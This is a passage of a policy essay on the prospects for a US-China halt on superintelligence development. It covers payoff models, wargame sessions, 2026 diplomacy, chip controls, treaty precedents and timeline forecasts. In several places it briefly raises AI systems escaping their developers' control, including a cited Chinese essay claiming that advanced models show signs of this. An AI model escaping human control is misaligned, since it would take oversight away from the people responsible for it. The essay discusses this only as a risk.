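Both games assume that each country would rather have a joint halt than a joint race. Leaders who think the danger is small and the benefits are enormous may prefer the race. They would turn down a halt even if their rival offered one that it could not break. Game theorists call this a deadlock. In the essay's model, it arises when r is low and the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing. A reader of the essay suggests that leaders might also prefer the race for a personal reason, because building superintelligence quickly could determine whether they die of old age or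 live more or less indefinitely. The essay's author doubts that people in government think about this yet, though the heads of AI companies might.

At the other extreme, racing could be so dangerous that a country does best to halt whatever its rival does. If only the winner's AI matters, this happens only when r is 100 percent. But if a loser's misaligned AI could also cause a catastrophe, a second racer adds to the danger, and a country that was frightened enough would halt even if its rival kept racing.

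One could also reject the whole framework, because governments decide month by month while watching each other, rather than choosing once and in ignorance. They can also take small steps, so one could stop for a few weeks and extend the pause only if the other stopped too. Repetition usually helps cooperation because a country that cheats can expect to suffer for it later. A race to superintelligence may be an exception, since the winner might be too powerful to punish. Countries also aren't single players, and a president may want a halt that the army and the AI companies resist, or the reverse. The tables are therefore a poor guide to what governments will do, but they help identify what stands in the way of a halt. Inspections and reassurance can solve a stag hunt, and inspections with a credible penalty can solve a prisoner's dilemma, but neither can solve a deadlock.

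### Forty-three simulated races

Role-playing games, unlike payoff tables, let players bargain and change their minds. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI. In the 2019 tabletop version, two teams play states and two play multinational technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and allocates its research effort across a "technology tree", which sets out what it must discover before it can build more advanced technology. Teams commit to their moves without knowing the others' choices. A facilitator then resolves all the moves at once and tracks each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power.

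The sessions ran from September 2020 to July 2024 and totalled almost 200 hours of play. Afterwards, an expert in structured interviewing questioned the game's three senior facilitators about what they had seen. They reported that races made the simulated world less stable and that international cooperation was crucial for reducing catastrophic risks. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. The interests of companies and states were hard to reconcile, and an unexpected crisis could dramatically change the course of a game.

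These are the impressions of three people, and several of the study's authors helped design the game. They designed it partly to make players aware of catastrophic risks, so the danger was real within the game. Actual leaders may not believe in the danger, and they have more to lose than a game. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether governments would sign an agreement. Its more useful finding is that agreements were fragile even in a game designed to make the danger clear.

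### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. AI was a major subject of the second and third meetings. Trump's officials now call all AI, including today's systems, "super intelligence".

At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Trump had written earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interprets as continued opposition to guardrails. According to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), China's account of the talks adds that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. But both leaders rebuffed recent calls from the American technology industry, prompted by fears about control, to slow development,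 according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

At the meeting, the governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would tell each other. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue" in its version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

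The United States quickly set limits on the scope of its dialogue with China. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026) also reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the United States had asked the G20, a group of major economies, not to govern AI.

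Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described the agenda in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

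The third meeting took place on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. Trump told the other leaders that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*). Xi, by contrast, renewed his call for human control (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). The next day, Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not start major military operations on its own (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

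Governments can discuss AI risk without discussing a halt. Nothing that Trump and Xi have agreed limits what AI either country may train, so a government could keep all of these promises while racing to build superintelligence. The military agreement covers who gives the order to attack, but it doesn't limit how capable the AI advising that person may become.

The talks could still make a halt more likely indirectly. If one side used the incident channel to report an AI system that had escaped its developers' control, both governments might raise their estimates of the danger at about the same time. Officials who compare tests of advanced models might also come to agree on how to measure capability, which they would need to do before setting a limit on it. But the channel could equally make both governments feel safe enough to continue development.

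### Chip controls and distillation

On the day the presidents met in Shenzhen, a US rule took effect that tightened limits on Chinese AI. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting abroad the Nvidia chips they could not import. Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, would expect a year or more between major releases if it lost this access completely, about twice the present interval, the Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

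Controls like these have mixed effects on the prospects for a halt. They give the United States something to offer, since China would presumably like them lifted. They also give officials practice in tracking who owns and uses chips, which any halt would require. But China already complains that the controls hold its companies back, so it could easily see a halt as the same policy with a more appealing name. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they can buy under licence, because they are trying to develop a domestic supply, though he thinks they are many years behind. If Chinese companies catch up, Washington will have less to bargain with and will depend more on China's consent to inspections.

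The two governments also disagree about distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, The Next Web, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason China has narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese companies call it one factor among several.

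The dispute shows how an AI agreement could run into trouble even if inspectors saw everything. Washington and Beijing disagree less about what the Chinese companies did than about whether it was wrong. A treaty would have to settle many such questions in advance, such as whether training a small model on an old model's answers counts as forbidden development. If the American official is right about distillation, though, the United States would risk less by halting before China than is usually argued, because China would have less to copy once American progress stopped.

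### Why China might sign, and why it might refuse

China has a strategic reason to want a halt because it is behind. It is less likely than the United States to win the race, and American chip controls reduce its chances further, so it would give up less by stopping. If Chinese leaders came to expect the United States to reach superintelligence first, a halt would prevent that with the least sacrifice and would be much safer than sabotage or war.

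Chinese officials also speak about losing control of AI more openly than Trump does. In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The party's leaders have an obvious reason to fear AI that nobody controls, because the party tolerates no rival centre of power at home.

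But the *Qiushi* essay was not an offer to negotiate, and China can support "human control" without slowing anything down. A government risks little by asking for restraint when the other side is sure to refuse. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi urged leaders to keep technology development open, which fits badly with a ban on AI research. A halt would also require China to let American inspectors into its data centres, including some that its army may use. If everyone stopped where they were, China would be agreeing to stay behind the United States, with fewer and worse chips.

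China would probably be more willing to discuss a halt than its present behaviour suggests, because the United States would have to give up more. It is much less clear whether China would accept inspections. Its public statements are poor evidence of whether it would, since it has never had to respond to a serious American proposal.

### Why the United States might sign, and why it might refuse

An American president could see a halt as a way to lock in a lead. If the United States and China stopped at the same time, American companies would keep the better models and the United States would keep more and better chips. The lead in models is a matter of months and could disappear through theft, distillation or a single Chinese discovery. Bessent has complained about "dangerous" Chinese models that people use in cyberattacks. A halt would also limit that threat by preventing more dangerous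 successors, which an American lead doesn't stop China from building.

Trump has also shown that he will personally make agreements about AI with Xi. His officials object mainly to global governance, and they might not see a deal between two presidents that way, especially if American inspectors enforced it in China. This administration would be much less likely to accept an arrangement run by an international agency, as in MIRI's draft treaty. Some supporters of a deal place their hopes in the next administration. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* wants Americans to elect a president who takes both the danger and cooperation with China seriously, and thinks the arguments should be ready by then.

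For now, the evidence that the United States would refuse is stronger. Berkowitz recalls that Trump has said beating China is the main thing that matters in AI, and in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent calls the lead of American laboratories the best defence against Chinese models. If they mean what they say, they are in a deadlock, because they would rather race than stop even if China were certain to keep its word. A better inspection system would not change their minds, and they would have to see the danger as greater or the lead as less valuable before they agreed to stop.

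The two governments could also want different kinds of halt. A limit slightly above the best American models at the time would let Chinese companies catch up, while an immediate stop would make the American lead permanent. This disagreement may be easier to settle than it sounds, because a lead of a few months matters little once development has stopped. The governments would probably find it harder to agree on how many chips each country may keep, because that determines who would be ahead if the halt collapsed.

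### What other countries could do

Even a perfect agreement between the United States and China would not bind other countries. Their halt would also make racing more attractive to third countries, because a state that could never have overtaken the two leaders might do so once they stopped. If five other countries were able to build the most advanced AI and each independently had a 90 percent chance of joining, the chance that all five would join would be 59 percent. With ten countries, it would be 35 percent.

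In practice, states would not decide independently. Few countries could train a leading model without chips that American or Chinese companies design, so the two powers could cut off any country that refused to join. The American licence rule, which already applies to data centres in third countries, is a small example of this leverage. MIRI's plan relies mostly on such pressure, while Plan A adds rewards. A determined holdout would probably need years to become dangerous, but the delay would not be permanent. At the rate of algorithmic progress that MIRI assumes, a country with a hundredth of the leaders' compute could match the models they had when they stopped in a little over four years. Research bans would lengthen that period only if the holdout could not make the algorithmic discoveries itself.

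Other governments may also want more restraint than the two leaders do. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, met Xi on 17 November and called the next day for governments to coordinate their oversight of AI. He proposed methods for monitoring the technology and sharing lessons from incidents, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026). Canada's account of the meeting mentions stronger cooperation but gives no mechanism or timetable. Countries like Canada cannot make the United States and China stop, but they could provide inspectors whom both sides trust more than each other's and host data centres that neither side controls alone. The AI Futures Project's deterrence scheme, for example, has Canada host China's chips.

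## What past treaties and technology bans show

Supporters of an AI halt cite the treaties that protected the ozone layer and slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, while critics cite treaties that countries secretly broke or openly abandoned. A precedent's relevance to a halt depends on how much states wanted what they gave up, whether they had already seen the harm, and whether anyone could detect cheating. It also depends on how long the agreement took to negotiate and how long it lasted. The table compares eight attempts on these points. The entries on value are rough judgements.

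| Attempt | Value to the states concerned | Harm seen first? | Checks | Time to agree | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946: all nuclear weapons | Very high | Yes | International ownership and inspection | Never agreed | Never began |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968: spread of nuclear weapons | High | Yes | International inspectors | About 3 years | Since 1970, with four nuclear-armed states now outside it |
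| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Low to the US, high to the Soviet Union | Partly, in Japan's wartime attacks on China | None | About 3 years | Since 1975, but the Soviet Union cheated from the start |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987: chemicals that destroy ozone | Moderate | Partly | Trade reports and air measurements | Under 1 year, after a framework treaty in 1985 | Since 1989 |
| Blinding laser ban, 1995 | Low | No | None | Under 2 years | Since 1998 |
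| Human reproductive cloning | Very low | No | National laws | UN talks from 2001 to 2005 produced only a declaration | No confirmed case so far |
| New START, 2010: number of deployed long-range nuclear weapons | High | Yes | Up to 18 inspections a year, data exchanges, satellites | About 1 year | 2011 to 2026, but Russia suspended it in 2023 |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015: material for nuclear weapons | High to Iran | Yes | Inspections and constant monitoring | About 2 years | From 2016 until the US left in 2018 |

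### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan is probably the closest precedent for a halt, because it asked the leading power to give up a decisive technology and its rival to stop pursuing it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the plan to a committee led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer among its advisers. In early 1946, the committee took about two months to design a system of international control. Its members thought inspections would not be enough, so they wanted a UN authority to own all the world's nuclear raw materials and carry out every dangerous activity itself. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain too much if the system collapsed. The AI Futures Project's idea of putting each power's data centres within the other's reach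 has a similar purpose.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal in June 1946, made its terms tougher. No country could veto punishment of a violator, and the first step would be a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end. The Soviet Union proposed instead that countries destroy all atomic bombs within three months, keep their vetoes and punish violations under their own laws. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice killed it. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, haggling continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957.

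Zaidi and Dafoe identify two obstacles that better diplomacy could not easily have removed. First, disarmament had to happen in stages, and any order of stages favoured one side. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining power lay in the secrecy of its research and its uranium supplies, and that Baruch wanted to know about both before deciding whether to continue. Second, any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to bomb.

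The first obstacle is smaller for AI today. Zaidi and Dafoe write that control might have succeeded under very different circumstances, such as equal military power, because the two sides could then have made matching sacrifices. American and Chinese AI companies are months apart, so both countries could stop on the same day and give up something similar. The second obstacle remains, although satellites already show where the largest data centres are.

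Even without these obstacles, the plan would probably have failed. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and many American officials wanted to keep theirs. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing much from the outcome of a single case, and think how people behaved is more instructive. Within ten months of Hiroshima, a proposal that would normally have looked naive became official American policy, but support for it turned out to be shallow. A frightening AI accident could likewise turn a seemingly naive proposal into official policy without deep support.

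### Inspections and cheating

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the Non-Proliferation Treaty among the strongest precedents for AI because it combines binding rules with an agency that checks whether states obey them. Finke notes that such control by an international body was unprecedented and attributes it to a strong belief in the danger. President Kennedy reportedly thought the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war.

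Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors uncovered its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. But far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than could have built them. The treaty let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their arsenals, so it is a weaker precedent for a halt by the leading AI powers. It is better evidence that the United States and China could hold back other countries once they had agreed between themselves.

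The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because its leaders saw little military use for them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then greatly expanded its programme under the cover of civilian research, employing tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat. American officials were suspicious, but the scale of the programme became clear only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

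The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program is a bad precedent for a ban on AI research. MIRI's proposed agreement relies partly on whistleblowers and on the small number of people with the necessary skills, yet the Soviet Union kept a much larger group mostly quiet for over fifteen years. The program is weaker evidence against limits on chips. An anthrax laboratory needs little electricity and can look like a vaccine laboratory, whereas a large AI project needs equipment that inspectors can count.

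New START had far better inspections, but it also required much less. Each side could still deploy 1,550 nuclear warheads, enough to destroy the other, so neither had to trust the other with its survival. This makes the treaty a closer precedent for a coordinated slowdown than for a halt. *Introducing Plan A* concludes from it that even good agreements expire. New START and its predecessor lasted a few decades before the war in Ukraine undermined them, which is another reason Plan A has a time limit.

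The United States left the Iran nuclear deal after electing a president who disliked it, even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. An AI halt would have to survive several American elections, and better inspections would not stop a government that no longer wanted it from leaving.

### Treaties that came after Hiroshima

Critics of an AI halt often object that nuclear treaties came after nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities, so leaders had already seen the danger. A halt would have to come before anyone built a superintelligence, because by the time one had shown what it could do, it might be too late to stop it. Governments would therefore be acting on a theory that many experts reject. They would also be restricting a technology that companies already sell for programming and medical research, while nuclear weapons had no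 commercial market. A training run can also be harder to detect than a nuclear test, which shakes the ground for thousands of kilometres, because it can look like ordinary work in a data centre.

Zaidi and Dafoe accept most of this. They describe the risk of AI accidents as "more subtle, theory dependent, or fantastic seeming" than the risk from bombs. They add that once a country can retaliate after a surprise attack, further nuclear weapons add little to its security, while the strategic value of AI has no obvious limit. This difference may matter even more. New START was possible largely because the United States and Russia already had more weapons than they needed, and no government would say that about its AI.

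However, the objection depends on visible harm making agreement easier. The bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 also showed everyone how powerful the weapon was, and afterwards the Soviet Union accelerated its bomb programme and Britain restarted its own. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did not sign even a partial ban on nuclear tests until 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, in which no nuclear weapon exploded. A near miss may therefore make a treaty more likely than a successful demonstration would, and AI could produce near misses before a catastrophe. An AI system that escaped its developers and did limited damage would show that AI is hard to control, but not that it wins wars.

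Some of the differences also favour an agreement on AI. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the postwar superpowers had incompatible economic systems, knew little about each other and had more directly opposed interests than today's great powers. Because of trade and travel, the US and Chinese governments know more about each other than Truman and Stalin did, though they may have no more trust.

### Bans that came before the harm

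The ban on blinding lasers shows that governments can prohibit a weapon before it is widely used. By 1995, a Chinese company was marketing a portable laser that could damage eyes, and the United States was developing similar devices, but no army had used them to blind soldiers on a large scale. Governments then banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Scher and colleagues cite the ban as a precedent for preventing a dangerous technology instead of containing an existing one.

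The ban on blinding laser weapons required armies to give up very little. They could still use lasers to aim weapons and disable enemy sensors, and they had many other ways to injure soldiers. The ban was also narrow enough to define in a sentence. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), proposals to control military AI often limit specific, well-defined capabilities too, because broad bans are difficult and inspectors have trouble checking software. A halt on all AI above a certain level would be a much broader ban.

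Governments also acted before the harm on human cloning. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, dozens of countries soon banned the cloning of people. Almost every government opposed cloning people, but the UN failed to agree on a treaty because some countries also wanted to ban the cloning of embryos for medical research and others refused. In 2005, the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, which 34 countries voted against. Dangerous AI is at least as hard to separate from useful AI as cloning people is from cloning embryos for research. Low demand and the high failure rate in animals have probably done more than international law to prevent the cloning of people.

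The Montreal Protocol restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), commercially valuable gases used in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world. Two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the protocol two years later, while researchers were still establishing the hole's cause. Most of the harm governments feared, chiefly extra skin cancers, was decades away.

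The ban on CFCs shows that governments can restrict a profitable product on the basis of a forecast. But they also had evidence of a measured hole in the ozone layer, and chemical companies expected to sell substitutes. Cheating also left traces in the air, which anyone could sample. In 2018, scientists reported that someone was producing a banned CFC again, and others traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Air sampling can't detect a secret training run, and the only substitute for superintelligence would be less capable AI.

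A better counterexample may be the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against nuclear missiles, or even to develop such defences for use in space. Both had active missile defence programmes with powerful supporters. Missile defences had harmed no one. The fear was theoretical, that each side would respond to the other's defences by building more missiles. The talks took about two and a half years, and the treaty held for thirty, until the United States withdrew in 2002. The two governments checked compliance mostly by satellite. In 1983, satellites revealed a large Soviet radar in a forbidden location, and the Soviet government eventually admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

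Even here, many officials doubted that missile defences would work, which made them easier to give up. States hardly wanted laser weapons or cloning, and CFCs could be replaced. None of these bans covered something that leaders thought was about to make them both rich and dominant, which is how many people in Washington now see AI.

### Technologies that states chose not to build

*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects technologies that governments or companies delayed or dropped, often without any agreement. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological "death dust". Edward Teller's design for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered ended without a bomb. Investors in England ignored mechanised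 sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, because dangerous weapons that were never built get much less attention than those that were. People who do hear of one tend to assume that it would never have worked, even when officials dropped it because of its risks, a treaty or an internal quarrel. This is a fair warning against assuming that states always build whatever gives them an advantage.

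Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of restraint and says that many need much more investigation. Without a matching list of the technologies that states did pursue, we can't tell from these cases how often restraint happens. Motives are also hard to establish. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the view that petrol cars were more masculine, but their weak batteries are at least as good an explanation. If a technology failed because it was worse than its rivals, its failure is weak evidence about whether AI development could be halted.

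Maas is cautious about applying the list to AI. States found it easier to drop projects that took many years to produce benefits, that belonged to a single institution or that the public disliked. AI companies, by contrast, earn money from each step towards more capable systems, and several of them compete. Public aversion is the condition most likely to change, because it depends on how AI affects people in the next few years.

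### Negotiating time and AI timelines

Even governments that wanted a halt might not agree on one in time. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* estimates that the United States and China would need about four years to agree on rules for training dangerous AI, with a 90 percent chance of between two and eight. The estimate is based on negotiating times for five groups of past agreements. The group means ranged from 2.9 years for multilateral agreements since 1945 to 9.4 years for the inspection agreements that richer countries signed under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their weighted average was 4.5 years, which the paper reduces to about four on the assumption that frightened leaders would hurry. Countries negotiated the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights faster, in about two years, according to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*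 (2026), but that treaty doesn't limit how capable AI may become.

Some forecasters think two years would be too long. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The arrival of such an AI is roughly the deadline for MIRI's agreement. The forecasters put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

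In a conversation with Kokotajlo, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave runaway self-improvement a 10 to 20 percent chance within three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

The table below shows how much this disagreement matters. The figures are based on the four-year estimate and its range, assuming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and counting from the end of 2026.

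| Deadline for signing | Years available | Chance of signing in time, if the talks would eventually succeed |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 1 | Less than 0.1% |
| End of 2028 | 2 | 5% |
| End of 2029 | 3 | 25% |
| End of 2031 | 5 | 70% |
| End of 2039 | 13 | More than 99% |

A treaty negotiated at close to the usual speed would come too late on the AI Futures Project's forecast, but on Erdil's median forecast governments could fail twice and still have time to try again. The table is too generous in one respect, because the four years begin only when leaders and the public are seriously alarmed, and the talks may fail. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* estimates about a 40 percent chance of serious talks that eventually succeed, given such an alarm and a strong push from campaigners. With three years left, that reduces the chance of signing in time from 25 to 10 percent.

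It is too pessimistic in another respect, since a few past agreements may be a poor guide to what leaders would do in an emergency. For example, the 1963 test ban took nearly five years from the first formal talks, but less than two weeks from the start of the final round in Moscow. Negotiators had already worked through the technical disputes in the earlier years, which helped make the final round short. Drafting an AI treaty and testing inspection methods now could similarly shorten the work left to do once leaders are willing to act.

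Governments can also stop first and negotiate afterwards. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests in late 1958, without a treaty or inspectors, while they discussed a ban. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb during the pause. An informal AI pause would have the same weaknesses, but it could turn one year of negotiating time into three or four. The forecasts above assume that nobody slows down, so a pause could delay the dates they give.

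The forecasts also change quickly. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than its previous model had. By the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November forecast also surprised the people who made it. Forecasts that move by years within twelve months are a weak reason to give up on a treaty or to postpone work on one.

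### Why the comparison class largely decides the estimate

A historical estimate of the chance of a halt depends mostly on which cases are included. If success means that states held back for at least ten years, five of the eight attempts in the first table succeeded: the treaties on nuclear proliferation, ozone, lasers and long-range nuclear weapons, and the informal restraint on human cloning. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a small sample like this into a probability. It treats every success rate as equally likely at the start and, after s successes in n cases, gives (s + 1) / (n + 2) as the chance that the next case succeeds.

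| Comparison class | Successes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All eight attempts | 5 of 8 | 60% |
| Bans on things that nobody had yet used: lasers and cloning | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| Complete bans on weapons that a great power badly wanted: the Baruch Plan and biological weapons | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| The same, with missile defences added | 1 of 3 | 40% |

Each comparison class is defensible, and the estimates range from 25 to 75 percent. Adding one treaty to the third class raises its estimate by 15 percentage points. The estimates are also too high for a halt, because all eight attempts got as far as a serious proposal or a widespread ban, and nobody keeps a list of the ideas that governments never took up. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* found no good comparison class for how often proposed agreements come about.

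The average negotiating time has the same problem. Leaving out the inspection agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty lowers it from 4.5 to 3.3 years. Someone who expects inspections to be the hardest part of an AI treaty might use only those agreements and plan for nine years. All five groups also include only agreements that countries eventually signed, so failed talks, such as those on the Baruch Plan, do not lengthen the average.

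The best historical comparison depends partly on what leaders believe. If they see superintelligence as a weapon that will give its owner control of the world, the natural comparison is the Baruch Plan. If they come to think that nobody could control it, they will have little desire for it, as with death dust, and the bans on unwanted technologies become more relevant. A single bad accident could move leaders from the first view to the second, which would change the historical estimate even without a new treaty.

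## How reliable judgements of political feasibility are

Historical comparisons give such different answers that most people who call a halt unrealistic are really relying on their own judgement. Some are very confident in it. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* grants that few serious people want to freeze all AI forever, but argues that geopolitics rules out even a conditional slowdown among the few leading developers. Critics of such verdicts have an argument of their own:

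1. People are bad at forecasting large political changes.
2. Whether a political change is feasible depends partly on what people believe about it and do about it.

Therefore, nobody should be confident that a halt is impossible.

The set-aside argument claims that a halt will not happen, whatever we do. If people forecast political change poorly, and their beliefs and efforts influence the outcome, there is reason to doubt both that a halt will not happen and that our actions make no difference. Someone can accept this and still think a halt very unlikely.

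### Experts' forecasting records

Over about two decades from the mid-1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reports that they did little better than chance and worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. About 15 percent of the events they had called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of the events they had called certain did not.

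Experts' judgements of impossibility were still informative, despite the 15 percent figure. Most of Tetlock's questions had three possible answers, typically no change, more of something or less of it, so an answer picked at random would be right about a third of the time. Outcomes that experts called impossible had about a third of the odds of a random pick. If an expert's "impossible" is as informative about a halt, someone who would otherwise give a halt a 10 percent chance should lower that to about 4 percent. The calculation is rough, but it gives a sensible idea of how far to trust a confident sceptic.

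Tetlock's results also support the sceptics in one way. Rules that predicted more of the same beat most experts, and such rules would predict no halt.

Forecasters do better on short-range questions. In tournaments that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015, Tetlock's best volunteers gave probabilities that closely matched how often things happened, but most of the questions resolved within about a year. In his earlier study, experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance about five years out. Tetlock and colleagues later checked forecasts of up to 25 years made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists had beaten generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. A bomb programme takes years and leaves signs that a specialist can study, whereas borders often change when a state suddenly collapses. By the same reasoning,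 specialists would be more likely to foresee a halt that followed years of negotiation than one that followed a frightening accident.

President Kennedy's warning about nuclear weapons is a well-known example of a forecast that underestimated restraint. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, he told reporters that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. By the end of 1975, six countries had tested a nuclear device and Israel probably also had a weapon. Even now, only nine countries have nuclear weapons.

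But Kennedy had added "unless we are successful", meaning successful in limiting the spread of the bomb. Governments then did much of what he wanted, including signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. His warning is therefore poor evidence that people forecast badly, and better evidence that a forecast can help to prevent what it predicts.

### Kuran's explanation of 1989

In January 1989, East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, said that the Berlin Wall would still be standing in 50 or even 100 years. It opened that November. A few months later, a survey asked East Germans whether, a year before the revolution, they had expected such a peaceful one. Five percent said yes, and 76 percent said it had taken them completely by surprise. The economist Timur Kuran cites the survey in *Now Out of Never* (1991), where he wanted to explain why the revolution surprised the millions of people who took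 part in it.

Kuran's explanation starts from the fact that people who dislike a government often hide it, which he calls preference falsification. Speaking out alone is dangerous, but it is safer in a crowd, so each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must already be protesting before they will join. Thresholds vary with how brave or angry people are. Nobody can observe these thresholds, so nobody knows how close the country is to an uprising.

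Kuran illustrates this with ten people who each join a protest once a certain percentage of the group is protesting. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone, which makes 10 percent, and the protest stops there because everyone else needs at least 20. If the police then mistreat one of the two people with a threshold of 20, and her threshold drops to 10, she joins and brings the protest to 20 percent. That is enough for the other person with a threshold of 20, who brings it to 30 percent, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.

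If the third person's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the same incident would have brought out only one more protester. In either case, an observer would have seen one protester out of ten before the incident. A small difference in one person's private feelings decides whether there is a revolution, and even a very good forecaster could miss it.

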